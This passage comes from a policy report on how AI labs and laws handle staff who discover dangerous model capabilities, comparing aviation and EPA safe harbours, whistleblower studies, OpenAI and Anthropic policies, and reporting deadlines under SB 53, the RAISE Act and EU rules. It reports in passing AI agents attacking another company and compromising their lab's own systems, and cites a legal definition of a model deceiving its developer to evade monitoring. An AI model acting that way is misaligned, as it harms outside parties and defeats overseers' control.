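Companies do use EPA's policy. By October 1999, less than four years after it took effect, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the number had risen every year. In EPA's survey of users, 88 per cent said they would use it again. That is a good sign, but the survey covered only organisations that had chosen to disclose, so companies that found a violation and kept quiet were not asked why.

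Winston & Strawn's *EPA Announces Renewed Emphasis on Self-Disclosure of Violations* (2018), a law firm's summary, reports more recent figures of about 545 disclosures a year through an online system that EPA launched in 2015, and a 75 per cent increase since then. Easier filing may have caused the increase, but a simple comparison over time can't rule out other causes. More than half of the disclosures concerned emergency-planning rules. Companies may be more willing to admit such lapses than a violation that would shut down a production line, which is the closer parallel to a finding that delays a model's launch.

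FAA says it couldn't get much of the information it receives through ASAP any other way. That is plausible for sole-source reports, which describe events FAA has no other evidence of. But a count of reports doesn't show what share of all mistakes people report or how soon they report them. Testing the effect of a time limit would require comparing similar airlines with and without one, or comparing reporting delays before and after FAA relaxed its rule.

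### Thirty people who blew the whistle

Safe harbours mostly concern people who report their own violations, but there is separate evidence about people who report someone else's. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each case, Beri and Baker used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields, including why the person spoke up and what held them back.

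Beri and Baker give a range where the sources lacked information, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the higher one.

| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| First tip within a year of the discovery | At least 67% |
| First tip went to someone inside the organisation | 50% |
| Last tip went to someone outside | At least 83% |
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
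| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unjustly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Had a moral motive, perhaps among others | At least 87% |
| Had a financial motive | 27% |
| Had to overcome fear of retaliation | 43–83% |
| Had to overcome doubt that anyone would act | 40–83% |
| Had to overcome social pressure | 47–77% |

Half of these people first told someone in their own organisation, but most ended up going to a regulator, a journalist or another outsider. This shift is the pattern most relevant to an internal channel, and Beri and Baker note that an earlier study by Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same movement towards independent recipients. A likely reason is that people doubted anyone would act, as they did in at least 12 of the 30 cases. ASAP tries to counter that doubt by telling each person whose report it accepts how the matter ended.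 The airline may reject the committee's recommendation on a wider problem, but the programme records the reason.

The figures on delay are of little use to a lab because they group together everyone who reported within a year. A year is a short delay in a fraud that lasts three years, the median length of the wrongdoing in the 19 ongoing cases with a known end. But a lab could release its model while a whistleblower waited two months to report, and the figures would not distinguish that whistleblower from one who reported overnight.

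A sample of 30 is also small. If 20 of 30 randomly chosen cases have some feature, the true share could lie between about 49 and 81 per cent. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and two more serious problems. Their cases are famous, which probably explains why so few of the people were anonymous. The cases also include only people who reported and succeeded.

That last restriction makes it impossible to tell from the sample what causes people to speak up. Fear of retaliation was clearly present for 13 of the 30 whistleblowers, or 43 per cent. We would see that share if 43 per cent of everyone who discovers wrongdoing had this fear and it had no effect on whether they reported. We would also see it if three quarters of them were afraid and their fear made them only a quarter as likely to report as the others. Protection against retaliation would greatly increase reporting in the second case but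 have no effect in the first.

The high share of moral motives is open to the same objection. People with strong principles may be more likely to report, or most people may have some moral motive, including those who stay silent. Beri and Baker tried to compare whistleblowers with colleagues who kept quiet, but the information about the colleagues was too sparse to publish.

One conflict of interest, worry about how the report would affect the organisation, was a deterrent for only 2 of the 30 whistleblowers and was absent in 25 cases. But the sample includes only people who reported, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent out of loyalty.

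### Money and anonymity

Only 4 of the 30 whistleblowers used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample can't show how well rewards work. Beri and Baker instead cite a 2023 review by Wallmeier of experiments in which people could report wrongdoing. The review found that financial rewards make reporting more likely, but it found conflicting evidence on whether they make people who would have reported on principle less willing to do so.

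The best-known reward programme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions that result from their tips, and those sanctions came to more than $4 billion between 2010 and 2023. Even where the law offers a large payment, money may not be the main motive. Beri and Baker cite interviews by Kesselheim and colleagues with 26 people who had exposed drug companies under a law that entitled them to 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovered. The interviewees' three most common motives were integrity, justice and altruism. Half also reported health problems from stress.

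Rewards bring in many tips that lead nowhere. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 whistleblowers, roughly one for every 530 tips. Awards may relate to tips from earlier years, so this isn't a true success rate. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that 30 to 50 staff handle the tips, which would mean at least 500 per person each year. A lab would get far fewer tips, but people who can check a claim about a cyberattack or a biological weapon are also scarce. Beri and Baker warn that a programme that handles tips badly will attract fewer tips.

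Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine can also reward delay, as a rising bonus does. Suppose a company's eventual fine grows by $1 million for every month that a fraud continues, and the whistleblower receives 20 per cent. Each month of silence adds $200,000 to the reward, unless someone else reports first or the programme cuts payments to people who wait. In an AI lab, a bonus based on how dangerous a capability proved to be could tempt the finder to delay reporting it for another month to make it look more impressive.

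Beri and Baker suggest that rewards may be unnecessary for people like auditors, whose job already gives them reasons to find and report problems. The same reasoning would apply to a lab's red-teamers, who are paid to look for dangerous capabilities, but not to an engineer who comes across one by accident and may have nothing to gain and something to lose by reporting it.

There is little evidence on anonymity. Four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity and got it, though two later lost it. Staying anonymous removes the most obvious target for retaliation, so Beri and Baker recommend that an outside whistleblower office accept anonymous tips. They also note that being named has an advantage, because everyone can then see if the employer punishes the whistleblower.

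ASRS avoids the choice by keeping the reporter's name just long enough to ask questions. A lab would struggle to copy this. If five people have access to a model and one of them reports what it did on a particular night, removing the name won't hide who reported it. The reporter may also have to repeat the test in front of specialists soon afterward. A lab can still limit who learns the name, but the reporter will probably need protection that works even if everyone knows it.

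### How far the lessons carry over to AI labs

These schemes mainly protect staff from punishment for a violation. An honest finder has usually done nothing wrong, so a promise not to punish them offers little. The promise becomes valuable if the finder has broken a rule, for example by running a test without permission, or has already waited too long to report. A safe harbour for late reports, like the FAA's treatment of sole-source reports, would help those who have waited.

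It would not solve the finder's conflict of interest. A pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude may have to retrain, but a research team that reports a dangerous capability may lose its model. EPA's policy is a closer parallel, because a company that discloses a violation has to stop it and pay for the repair. But the agency offers only a reduced penalty, not compensation for doing what the law already required. Neither regulator has had to compensate anyone for losing legitimate work.

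Fraud and pollution break existing rules, but a new capability may not break any. About 23 per cent of Beri and Baker's cases concerned fraud and another 20 per cent safety violations. In such cases, an employee can compare what happened with a law or a manual. Someone who discovers a new capability has to judge without precedent whether it is dangerous, often without knowing what the lab's specialists would think. Beri and Baker expect that even violations of AI regulations will often be unclear, and they propose a body that advises people before they report. A lab can also write its own rule requiring staff to report certain observations, whether or not anyone has done anything wrong.

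Prompt reporting also matters more in a lab than in aviation. Most reports of pilots' mistakes concern something that ended when the aircraft returned to its course. They help prevent later mistakes, and they lose little of their value in 10 days. Wei and Heim distinguish a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm, from a near miss and from an event that causes harm. A dangerous capability is a hazard that continues for as long as people can use the model. Even a 10-day limit would have let someone who found a dangerous capability in Mythos Preview wait for about a quarter of the time between the model's internal release and its announcement.

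Of the features a lab might copy from these programs, the exclusions would do the most damage. The Aviation Safety Reporting System doesn't protect people who report accidents, and the EPA doesn't protect companies whose violations may have posed an imminent danger. Those limits make sense for people who caused the harm, because the public would not accept a company escaping its penalty after poisoning a river. They would be perverse for staff who discover a dangerous capability, who would lose protection just when the capability was most dangerous. A lab can avoid this by excluding misconduct, such as sabotage or deliberate misuse of the model, while protecting the finder however serious the discovery is.

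In aviation, NASA also publishes findings from the reports it receives so that other pilots can avoid the same mistakes. Wei and Heim caution that sharing information about security weaknesses, and perhaps about the misuse of AI, is risky, whereas sharing information about ordinary safety hazards is essential for learning. A description of how a model broke into a hardened system is information about a security weakness, so a lab that wants to show staff that reports lead to action may have to tell them what it changed without revealing what the finder saw.

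Finally, a channel has to be open to whoever is likely to see the hazard first. Reports about pesticides reach US authorities through farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because no single group sees all the harm. Wei and Heim expect information about AI incidents to be similarly scattered. In a lab, a contractor could be the first to notice a dangerous capability. Under EPA's policy, contractors who work at a plant may count as the company's own staff when the agency determines the date of a discovery, whereas ASAP covers contractors only if the contract provides for it.

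## What do AI companies' channels and the laws behind them provide?

Large AI companies give staff several places to take a safety concern, but most keep the detailed rules private. OpenAI publishes its policy, which sets no deadline for reporting a dangerous capability. California, New York and the European Union have adopted reporting deadlines, but these mostly concern incidents, so discovering a dangerous capability in testing usually doesn't trigger them.

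### What the companies have published

According to AIWI, AI companies keep their whistleblowing policies private, except for OpenAI, which published its own only after the controversy over its exit agreements. The current version, called the Raising Concerns Policy, dates from 12 January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked the companies about their whistleblowing policies. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) records that Anthropic and xAI each had a policy but did not publish it. In an earlier round, reported in *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said its policy applied only to its own employees, but people deciding whether to join the company would still have good reason to read it.

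Anthropic has disclosed more than xAI has. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic's website lists three main channels for AI safety concerns and promises confidentiality. Anthropic also told the institute whom its policy covers and how it protects people who report outside the company.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its published set of rules for handling dangerous models. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, staff could also anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the details may differ today.

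| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the policy public?** | Yes | No, as of November 2025 | No, as of November 2025 | No, according to AIWI |
| **Who may report** | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Unpublished | Employees | Unpublished |
| **What counts** | Misconduct, or any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm | AI safety concerns; breaches of the scaling policy | Unpublished | Unpublished |
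| **Who receives it** | Colleagues and managers in normal discussions, or Compliance | Three main channels; the Responsible Scaling Officer for breaches (2025) | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Anonymity** | Yes | Yes for breaches of the scaling policy (2025) | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Feedback** | Yes, when the review ends | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Time limit for the finder** | No figure | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
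| **Time limit for the receiver** | No figure for safety concerns; 2 business days and 30 days for misconduct | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| **Is the board told?** | Where appropriate | Yes, about substantial breaches of the scaling policy (2025) | Unpublished | Unpublished |

"Unpublished" means that the company has released no policy written for staff who work on frontier AI. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that include ways to report misconduct, but these codes give little guidance to someone whose model has done something alarming when no colleague has done anything wrong.

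### How OpenAI handles a report about a capability

OpenAI has one procedure for reporting misconduct, such as fraud, harassment or an intentional breach of its AI rules, and another for AI safety concerns. It lists "emerging risk from new model capabilities" as an example of a safety concern, so someone who reports such a risk doesn't have to show that anyone broke a rule. A reasonable belief that the matter needs more attention is enough for protection against retaliation, and only knowingly false or misleading reports lose that protection.

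OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns first in ordinary research, launch and policy discussions, because resolving them can take a lot of context. Anyone who is unsure how to do this, feels uncomfortable or thinks the issue needs more attention can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI states that it can't use the line's metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and Compliance can send that person questions through the line.

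Compliance then consults specialists. It may conclude that the right people are already making the decision, or it may escalate the concern to senior leadership, to an internal leadership group called the Safety Advisory Group, or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process is meant to check that the right decision-makers have enough information, and OpenAI does not regard it as a formal investigation. That suits a capability finding well, since there may be no wrongdoing to investigate.

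The two procedures differ most in their time limits. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and gives an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. It sets no specific time limits for safety concerns, which it says staff should raise "in a timely way" and managers should escalate promptly.

A researcher who reports that a colleague deliberately skipped a required safety test can expect an acknowledgement within two business days, but OpenAI has made no promise about when anyone will reply to a report that a model can break into hospital networks. A dispute about a model's abilities may be impossible to settle within 30 days. That is a reason not to set a deadline for the decision, but it doesn't explain why Compliance can't acknowledge the report by the next morning.

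OpenAI defines retaliation fairly broadly. Besides dismissal and demotion, the definition includes reducing someone's responsibilities, isolating them or singling them out. That addresses some of the "subtle, indirect consequences" that one insider feared. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a researcher may find it hard to prove that a poor review was a punishment.

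Even perfect protection from retaliation would not remove the finder's conflict of interest. If OpenAI pauses a model because of a report and the finder's team loses its project, that loss is not retaliation under the policy, which exists to make such pauses possible. The policy also does not entitle the team to replacement computing time or credit for the discovery.

The policy also covers contractors, but according to a footnote, they should report possible misconduct to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. A contractor who sees a dangerous capability could easily assume that the footnote applies to safety concerns as well. The report would then go first to the contractor's employer, where probably nobody can restrict access to the model.

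### How a finding leads to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out what the company does once it takes a capability seriously. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards to use. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group also reviews reports on capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision.

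OpenAI restricted some work on Astra within days of the first evaluations, well before it confirmed the Critical designation that requires stronger safeguards. The evaluations were planned, and people who could act on the results were already listening to the specialists who ran them.

The path is longer for the researcher in the earlier example, who saw a model write a working attack on 2 March in their own session. They might first tell a team lead, who may be responsible for the launch. If the lead doesn't act, the researcher can tell Compliance, which has to find specialists who understand the attack. The specialists may want to reproduce it before Compliance goes to the Safety Advisory Group, which then has to advise the leadership. Once the team lead knows, four transfers remain. If each takes three working days, the leadership hears about the attack more than two weeks after the team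 lead. OpenAI's published documents set no time limit for any of these transfers.

A hesitant researcher may find some encouragement in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats a single round of testing a model as a lower bound on what it can do, since better tools or prompts may bring out more. By that standard, even an inconclusive observation is worth reporting.

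OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) connects the rewrite to an unreleased model that reached outside systems during a cyber test.

That same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Either way, a researcher may not know which specialist to approach after a reorganisation. This is a reason to provide a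 contact, such as Compliance, whose address stays the same when research teams move.

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, staff tested a model and compiled a report on its capabilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was safely below the threshold. Before deploying it, they had to share their decision and the report with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

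Suppose an Anthropic engineer had seen a model give unexpectedly good advice on making a known biological weapon. Under version 2.2 of the company's policy, the finding would have belonged in the capability report, and the policy provided for internal teams to give feedback on such reports. If the engineer saw that the report omitted the finding, they could have told the Responsible Scaling Officer anonymously that the company might be breaching its policy. But the anonymous route was only for breaches, and a surprising capability is not a breach, so the engineer would have had to raise the original observation through one of Anthropic's other channels, whose rules are private.

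### How outsiders rate the arrangements

The broadest assessment covers companies' safety frameworks, the published documents that explain how they will manage severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave reasons and supporting quotations for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

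Stelling and colleagues' criteria for governance include risk culture, which covers "speak-up culture". The median score for overall governance was 20 per cent, while a company that copied the best existing commitment on every governance criterion would score 75 per cent. This gap of 55 percentage points was the largest of the four areas they assessed, so companies could improve a great deal just by adopting one another's commitments.

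Two of their results bear on internal reports. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on listed categories such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If planned tests cover only the listed dangers, a lab depends on individual staff to notice the others. Seven of the 12 companies also scored zero on internal audit, so nobody outside the research teams at those companies has a documented duty to check whether findings reach the people who need them.

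These scores measure what companies have written down, and a lab's culture and practice may be better or worse than its framework suggests. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A framework score may also miss a reporting channel that a company describes in a separate policy, as OpenAI does.

AIWI and a group of experts evaluated the version of OpenAI's raising-concerns policy published in OpenAI (2024), and sent the company detailed findings. After the January revision, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. But most rivals publish no policy to compare it with, and AIWI had advised OpenAI on the changes, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

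California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a much harsher view of OpenAI. He sued the company in November 2026, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety and accountability. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that he described the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. But a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, which could reveal far more than any published policy about how staff warnings are passed on inside the company.

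After the suit, OpenAI announced that four outside evaluators would have access to its internal systems and hold discussions with its researchers and engineers. An evaluator who talks to staff every week may hear about an odd result that nobody has formally reported. But the evaluators' main task is to assess alignment and monitoring, so researchers shouldn't treat them as a reporting channel unless OpenAI says they can.

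### Whom does the law protect?

For most staff at US labs, the main protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the AI law research group LawAI, explains that this section bars employers from retaliating against workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, whether to the government or inside the company. But a dangerous capability may not violate any law or regulation. LawAI gives the example of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon after a little manipulation. If the company released the model anyway without breaking any law, section 1102.5 would not protect an employee who reported the danger.

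California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) partly closes this gap. Since January 2026, it has protected certain staff who have reasonable cause to believe their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers with authority over the employee, and colleagues with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

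The danger has to be extreme. According to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), the model must be capable of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, through one of the pathways the law lists. These include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and escape from human control. LawAI pointed out that an earlier draft would not have covered a model that gave terrorists excellent advice on conventional explosives. The final law keeps a similar list, so the gap probably remains.

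SB 53 also protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes red-teamers and safety researchers, but probably not the Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities overnight. Employees who discover a capability by accident are therefore the least likely to have this protection, even though planned tests have missed the kind of capability they find.

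SB 53 and Section 1102.5 together may cover more than either does alone. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If a lab's framework promises to assess new capabilities before release and managers ignore an engineer's finding, the engineer can plausibly report a violation of the law. Section 1102.5 would then protect them whatever their job. But this protection applies only after the lab has mishandled the finding, and a nervous engineer needs it for the first report.

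Ganz and Koch identify other weaknesses in whistleblower laws:

- Some states don't reliably protect "duty speech", meaning reports that people make as part of their job. An employer could argue that a red-teamer who reported a dangerous capability was only doing routine work.
- Statutes rarely mention equity. On self-reported figures, the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. That puts roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year at risk if a court leaves equity out of the compensation.
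- Foreign staff who lose their job may also lose their visa, and then have to fight the case from abroad.

They also recommend that the law protect people however long ago the alleged wrongdoing took place. A finder who had kept quiet for three weeks would still be protected if they then spoke up.

New York's general whistleblower law already uses a broader test, danger to public health or safety, without SB 53's list of pathways. Ganz and Koch prefer this approach for AI. It better suits staff who discover dangerous capabilities because nobody can list in advance every dangerous thing a model might learn to do.

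### What must an internal channel offer?

SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to run an internal process through which the staff it protects can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses. Companies such as Meta and xAI therefore need such a channel if they meet the law's thresholds, even though outsiders can't read their policies.

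Ganz and Koch would go further by making the channel independent of executive management and the legal team, preferably under the board, and by letting staff report directly to the board. OpenAI's channel falls short of this because Compliance decides whether a concern goes to the board's committee. But a board that received all half-formed observations would soon stop reading them. A sensible compromise might be to let Compliance filter reports but allow staff to appeal to the board.

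The EU Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Since 2 August 2026, the directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects more kinds of people than SB 53 does. The European appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders among them.

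To compare these rules, suppose that each one applied to the report that the researcher made on Monday 23 March.

| Rule | Latest date for acknowledgement | Latest date for an update or feedback |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | 25 March (a target) | 22 April |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | No date | No date; Compliance gives notice when the review ends |
| SB 53 | No date | About 23 April |
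| EU directive | 30 March | 30 June |

Drafters wrote these time limits for investigations of wrongdoing, and the limits are long for a model already in use. If someone had reported a danger in Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use, 24 February, the directive would have given Anthropic until 3 June, eight weeks after it announced the model, to provide feedback.

If a company takes no appropriate action within the European time limit, the directive may protect a reporter who goes to the press. A company that ignores a report therefore risks losing control of the information. The directive may also protect a reporter who goes to the press because they reasonably believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger. Ganz and Koch do not recommend such a rule for the United States, where protection for public disclosure would be unprecedented. LawAI cautions that publishing details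 of a dangerous capability could help other people reproduce it.

### When do the incident clocks start?

Other deadlines require the company to tell a public authority about an incident. They don't apply to the staff member who discovers it, but the company can meet them only if its staff report in time.

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

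- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

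New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the version the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours began when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, her office said they began when the company determines that an incident occurred. Waiting for that determination could delay a report by weeks. OpenAI had enough evidence to suspect that Astra was Critical almost four weeks before it confirmed this, and a company might take just as long to decide whether an event counts as an incident.

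The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Once signatories become aware that their model was involved in a serious incident, they must report it within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights.

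| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does a capability alone start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| RAISE Act | The developer learns of an incident or determines that one occurred | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
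| EU Whistleblower Directive | The channel receives a report of a possible breach of EU law | 7 days to acknowledge it, then 3 months for feedback | Only if the report also concerns a possible breach |

The state deadlines may not last. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would bar states from requiring incident reports, according to Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*.

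### Does one employee's knowledge count?

Under EPA's policy for companies that break environmental law, a company's 21 days start when any employee has a reasonable basis for believing that a violation has or may have occurred. SB 53 refers only to the developer's discovery, without specifying whether an employee's knowledge counts. Under section 2332 of California's Civil Code, an employer generally has notice of whatever its agent knows and should, with ordinary care, pass on. It is unclear whether courts would apply that rule to SB 53.

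Suppose an engineer recognises a critical safety incident on 2 March but tells managers only on 23 March. If the engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the 15 days ended on 17 March, and the company was already six days late when its managers found out. If the 15 days start when the managers find out, the company has until 7 April. The first reading gives the company a much stronger reason to make internal reporting fast and easy. It could also tempt an engineer to claim a later discovery date to spare the company a fine and avoid blame.

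Neither reading helps when nobody has noticed anything, as with the break-ins that went unnoticed in Anthropic's logs until July 2026. They may not have counted as incidents under SB 53 anyway, since its definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. Even if they had, a reporting period that starts with discovery would probably not have begun until July.

### What if there is a capability but no incident?

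On 2 March, the researcher saw a model write a working attack, a dangerous capability that had not yet harmed anyone. None of SB 53's four definitions fits. The fourth comes closest because it requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer, and this model only did what the researcher asked.

The laws instead deal with such findings through periodic reports. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code require developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Under SB 53, large developers send California a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. Mythos Preview's internal release and its announcement could both have fallen between two quarterly summaries.

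In Europe, companies must also update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. OpenAI's example is a material change in capabilities through further training. The company decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it sets no deadline in days for an update after a new finding. Its framework covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model will get around human oversight. A model whose danger is that it gives good advice on weapons could fall outside that framework until release, although the Preparedness Framework would still apply.

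Lawmakers had some reason to leave capabilities out of the deadlines for reporting incidents. An injury is easier to recognise than a capability, and a duty to report every alarming result within days would bury regulators in false alarms. But a narrower duty looks feasible. OpenAI told the public that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra the day after it reached that conclusion, and a law could require the same notice from every lab. The deadline would have to run from when the evidence emerged, because running it from the company's conclusion would give the company a reason to delay that conclusion.

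## What if the lab would rather not know, or not act?

A lab may prefer not to learn that its model is dangerous if knowing would hurt the lab more than the danger would. A confirmed finding may force it to pay for stronger safeguards, postpone a release or notify a regulator, while most of the harm prevented would have fallen on other people. Curello and Sinander's graduated deadlines are designed for the opposite case, where the principal wants the discovery and only the agent stands to lose by it.

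In the earlier research team example, an open model was worth 1 unit a week to the lab, and restricting a model known to be dangerous was worth 4. Suppose those 4 units are all avoided harm, and the lab would have borne only a fifth of it. Restricting the model is then worth 0.8 to the lab, less than the 1 it gets from leaving the model open, so the lab has no reason to reward a report or act on one.

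Real labs have mixed motives. OpenAI restricted work on Astra even though this hurt it somewhat, and a lab whose model gets out of control can be among the victims. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the attorney general's office says that OpenAI's experimental agents also compromised the company's own infrastructure. A lab's interests conflict most with public safety when a capability would mainly hurt people outside the lab, such as the ability to give good advice on making a biological weapon.

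### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

If the law makes a company disclose every risk it finds, the company can avoid bad news by not looking for it. Polinsky and Shavell model this problem in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), where firms can pay to learn how risky their products are. For any given amount of knowledge, consumers do better if firms have to share it. But firms learn more when disclosure is voluntary, because they can publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones. The benefit to society of this extra knowledge can outweigh the loss of disclosure. The model is about consumer products, so applying it to labs is an inference.

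In an invented example, a model has a 10 per cent chance of having a dangerous capability, and a conclusive test costs the lab 1 unit. A clean result is worth 2 units to the lab because customers trust the model more. If the lab has to disclose a dangerous result, safeguards and delay cost it 50 units. A dangerous model released without safeguards does 200 units of harm to other people.

| Rule | Lab's expected result without a test | Lab's expected result with a test | What the lab does |
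|---|---|---|---|
| The lab must disclose a dangerous result | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 = −4.2 | Doesn't test |
| The lab may keep a dangerous result quiet | 0 | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | Tests |
| The lab must disclose, and pays for all the harm | −0.1 × 200 = −20 | −4.2 | Tests |

The argument holds only if the lab is free not to test and outsiders cannot see whether it did. If they knew the lab had run a test, they could infer the result from its silence.

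Most of the harm must also fall on other people. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it was careful. Their original result still holds under a negligence rule, where the company pays only if it was careless. In the example, the lab tests if it expects to pay for more than 21 per cent of the harm. Liability may not reach that level in practice, because no lab could pay for a pandemic and victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model.

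The case for voluntary disclosure also relies on buyers protecting themselves. A customer who notices that a product has no published safety result can pay less for it or buy something else. People harmed by a biological weapon never bought the model, so they can't protect themselves this way. In the table's middle row, the lab tests the model but still releases a dangerous one without safeguards. The public benefits only if a lab that privately knows of the danger takes some precautions, such as guarding the model more closely. The argument for letting labs keep bad results private is therefore weaker than it is for consumer products.

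### Can the law require the test instead?

The obvious response to Polinsky and Shavell's result is to make testing compulsory. In the example, a compulsory test would leave the lab 4.2 units worse off and spare the public 20 units of harm.

The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives on 10 November 2026, takes this approach. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the most powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations to release a model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Access is currently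 voluntary under an executive order of 2 June 2026.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organisations check the developers of the largest models, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Wiblin reports that the draft federal bill Anthropic circulated would instead have stopped states from requiring independent evaluations or requiring companies to publish their tests. Anthropic has since said it will rewrite that part, and it appears willing to let states set standards for evaluators.

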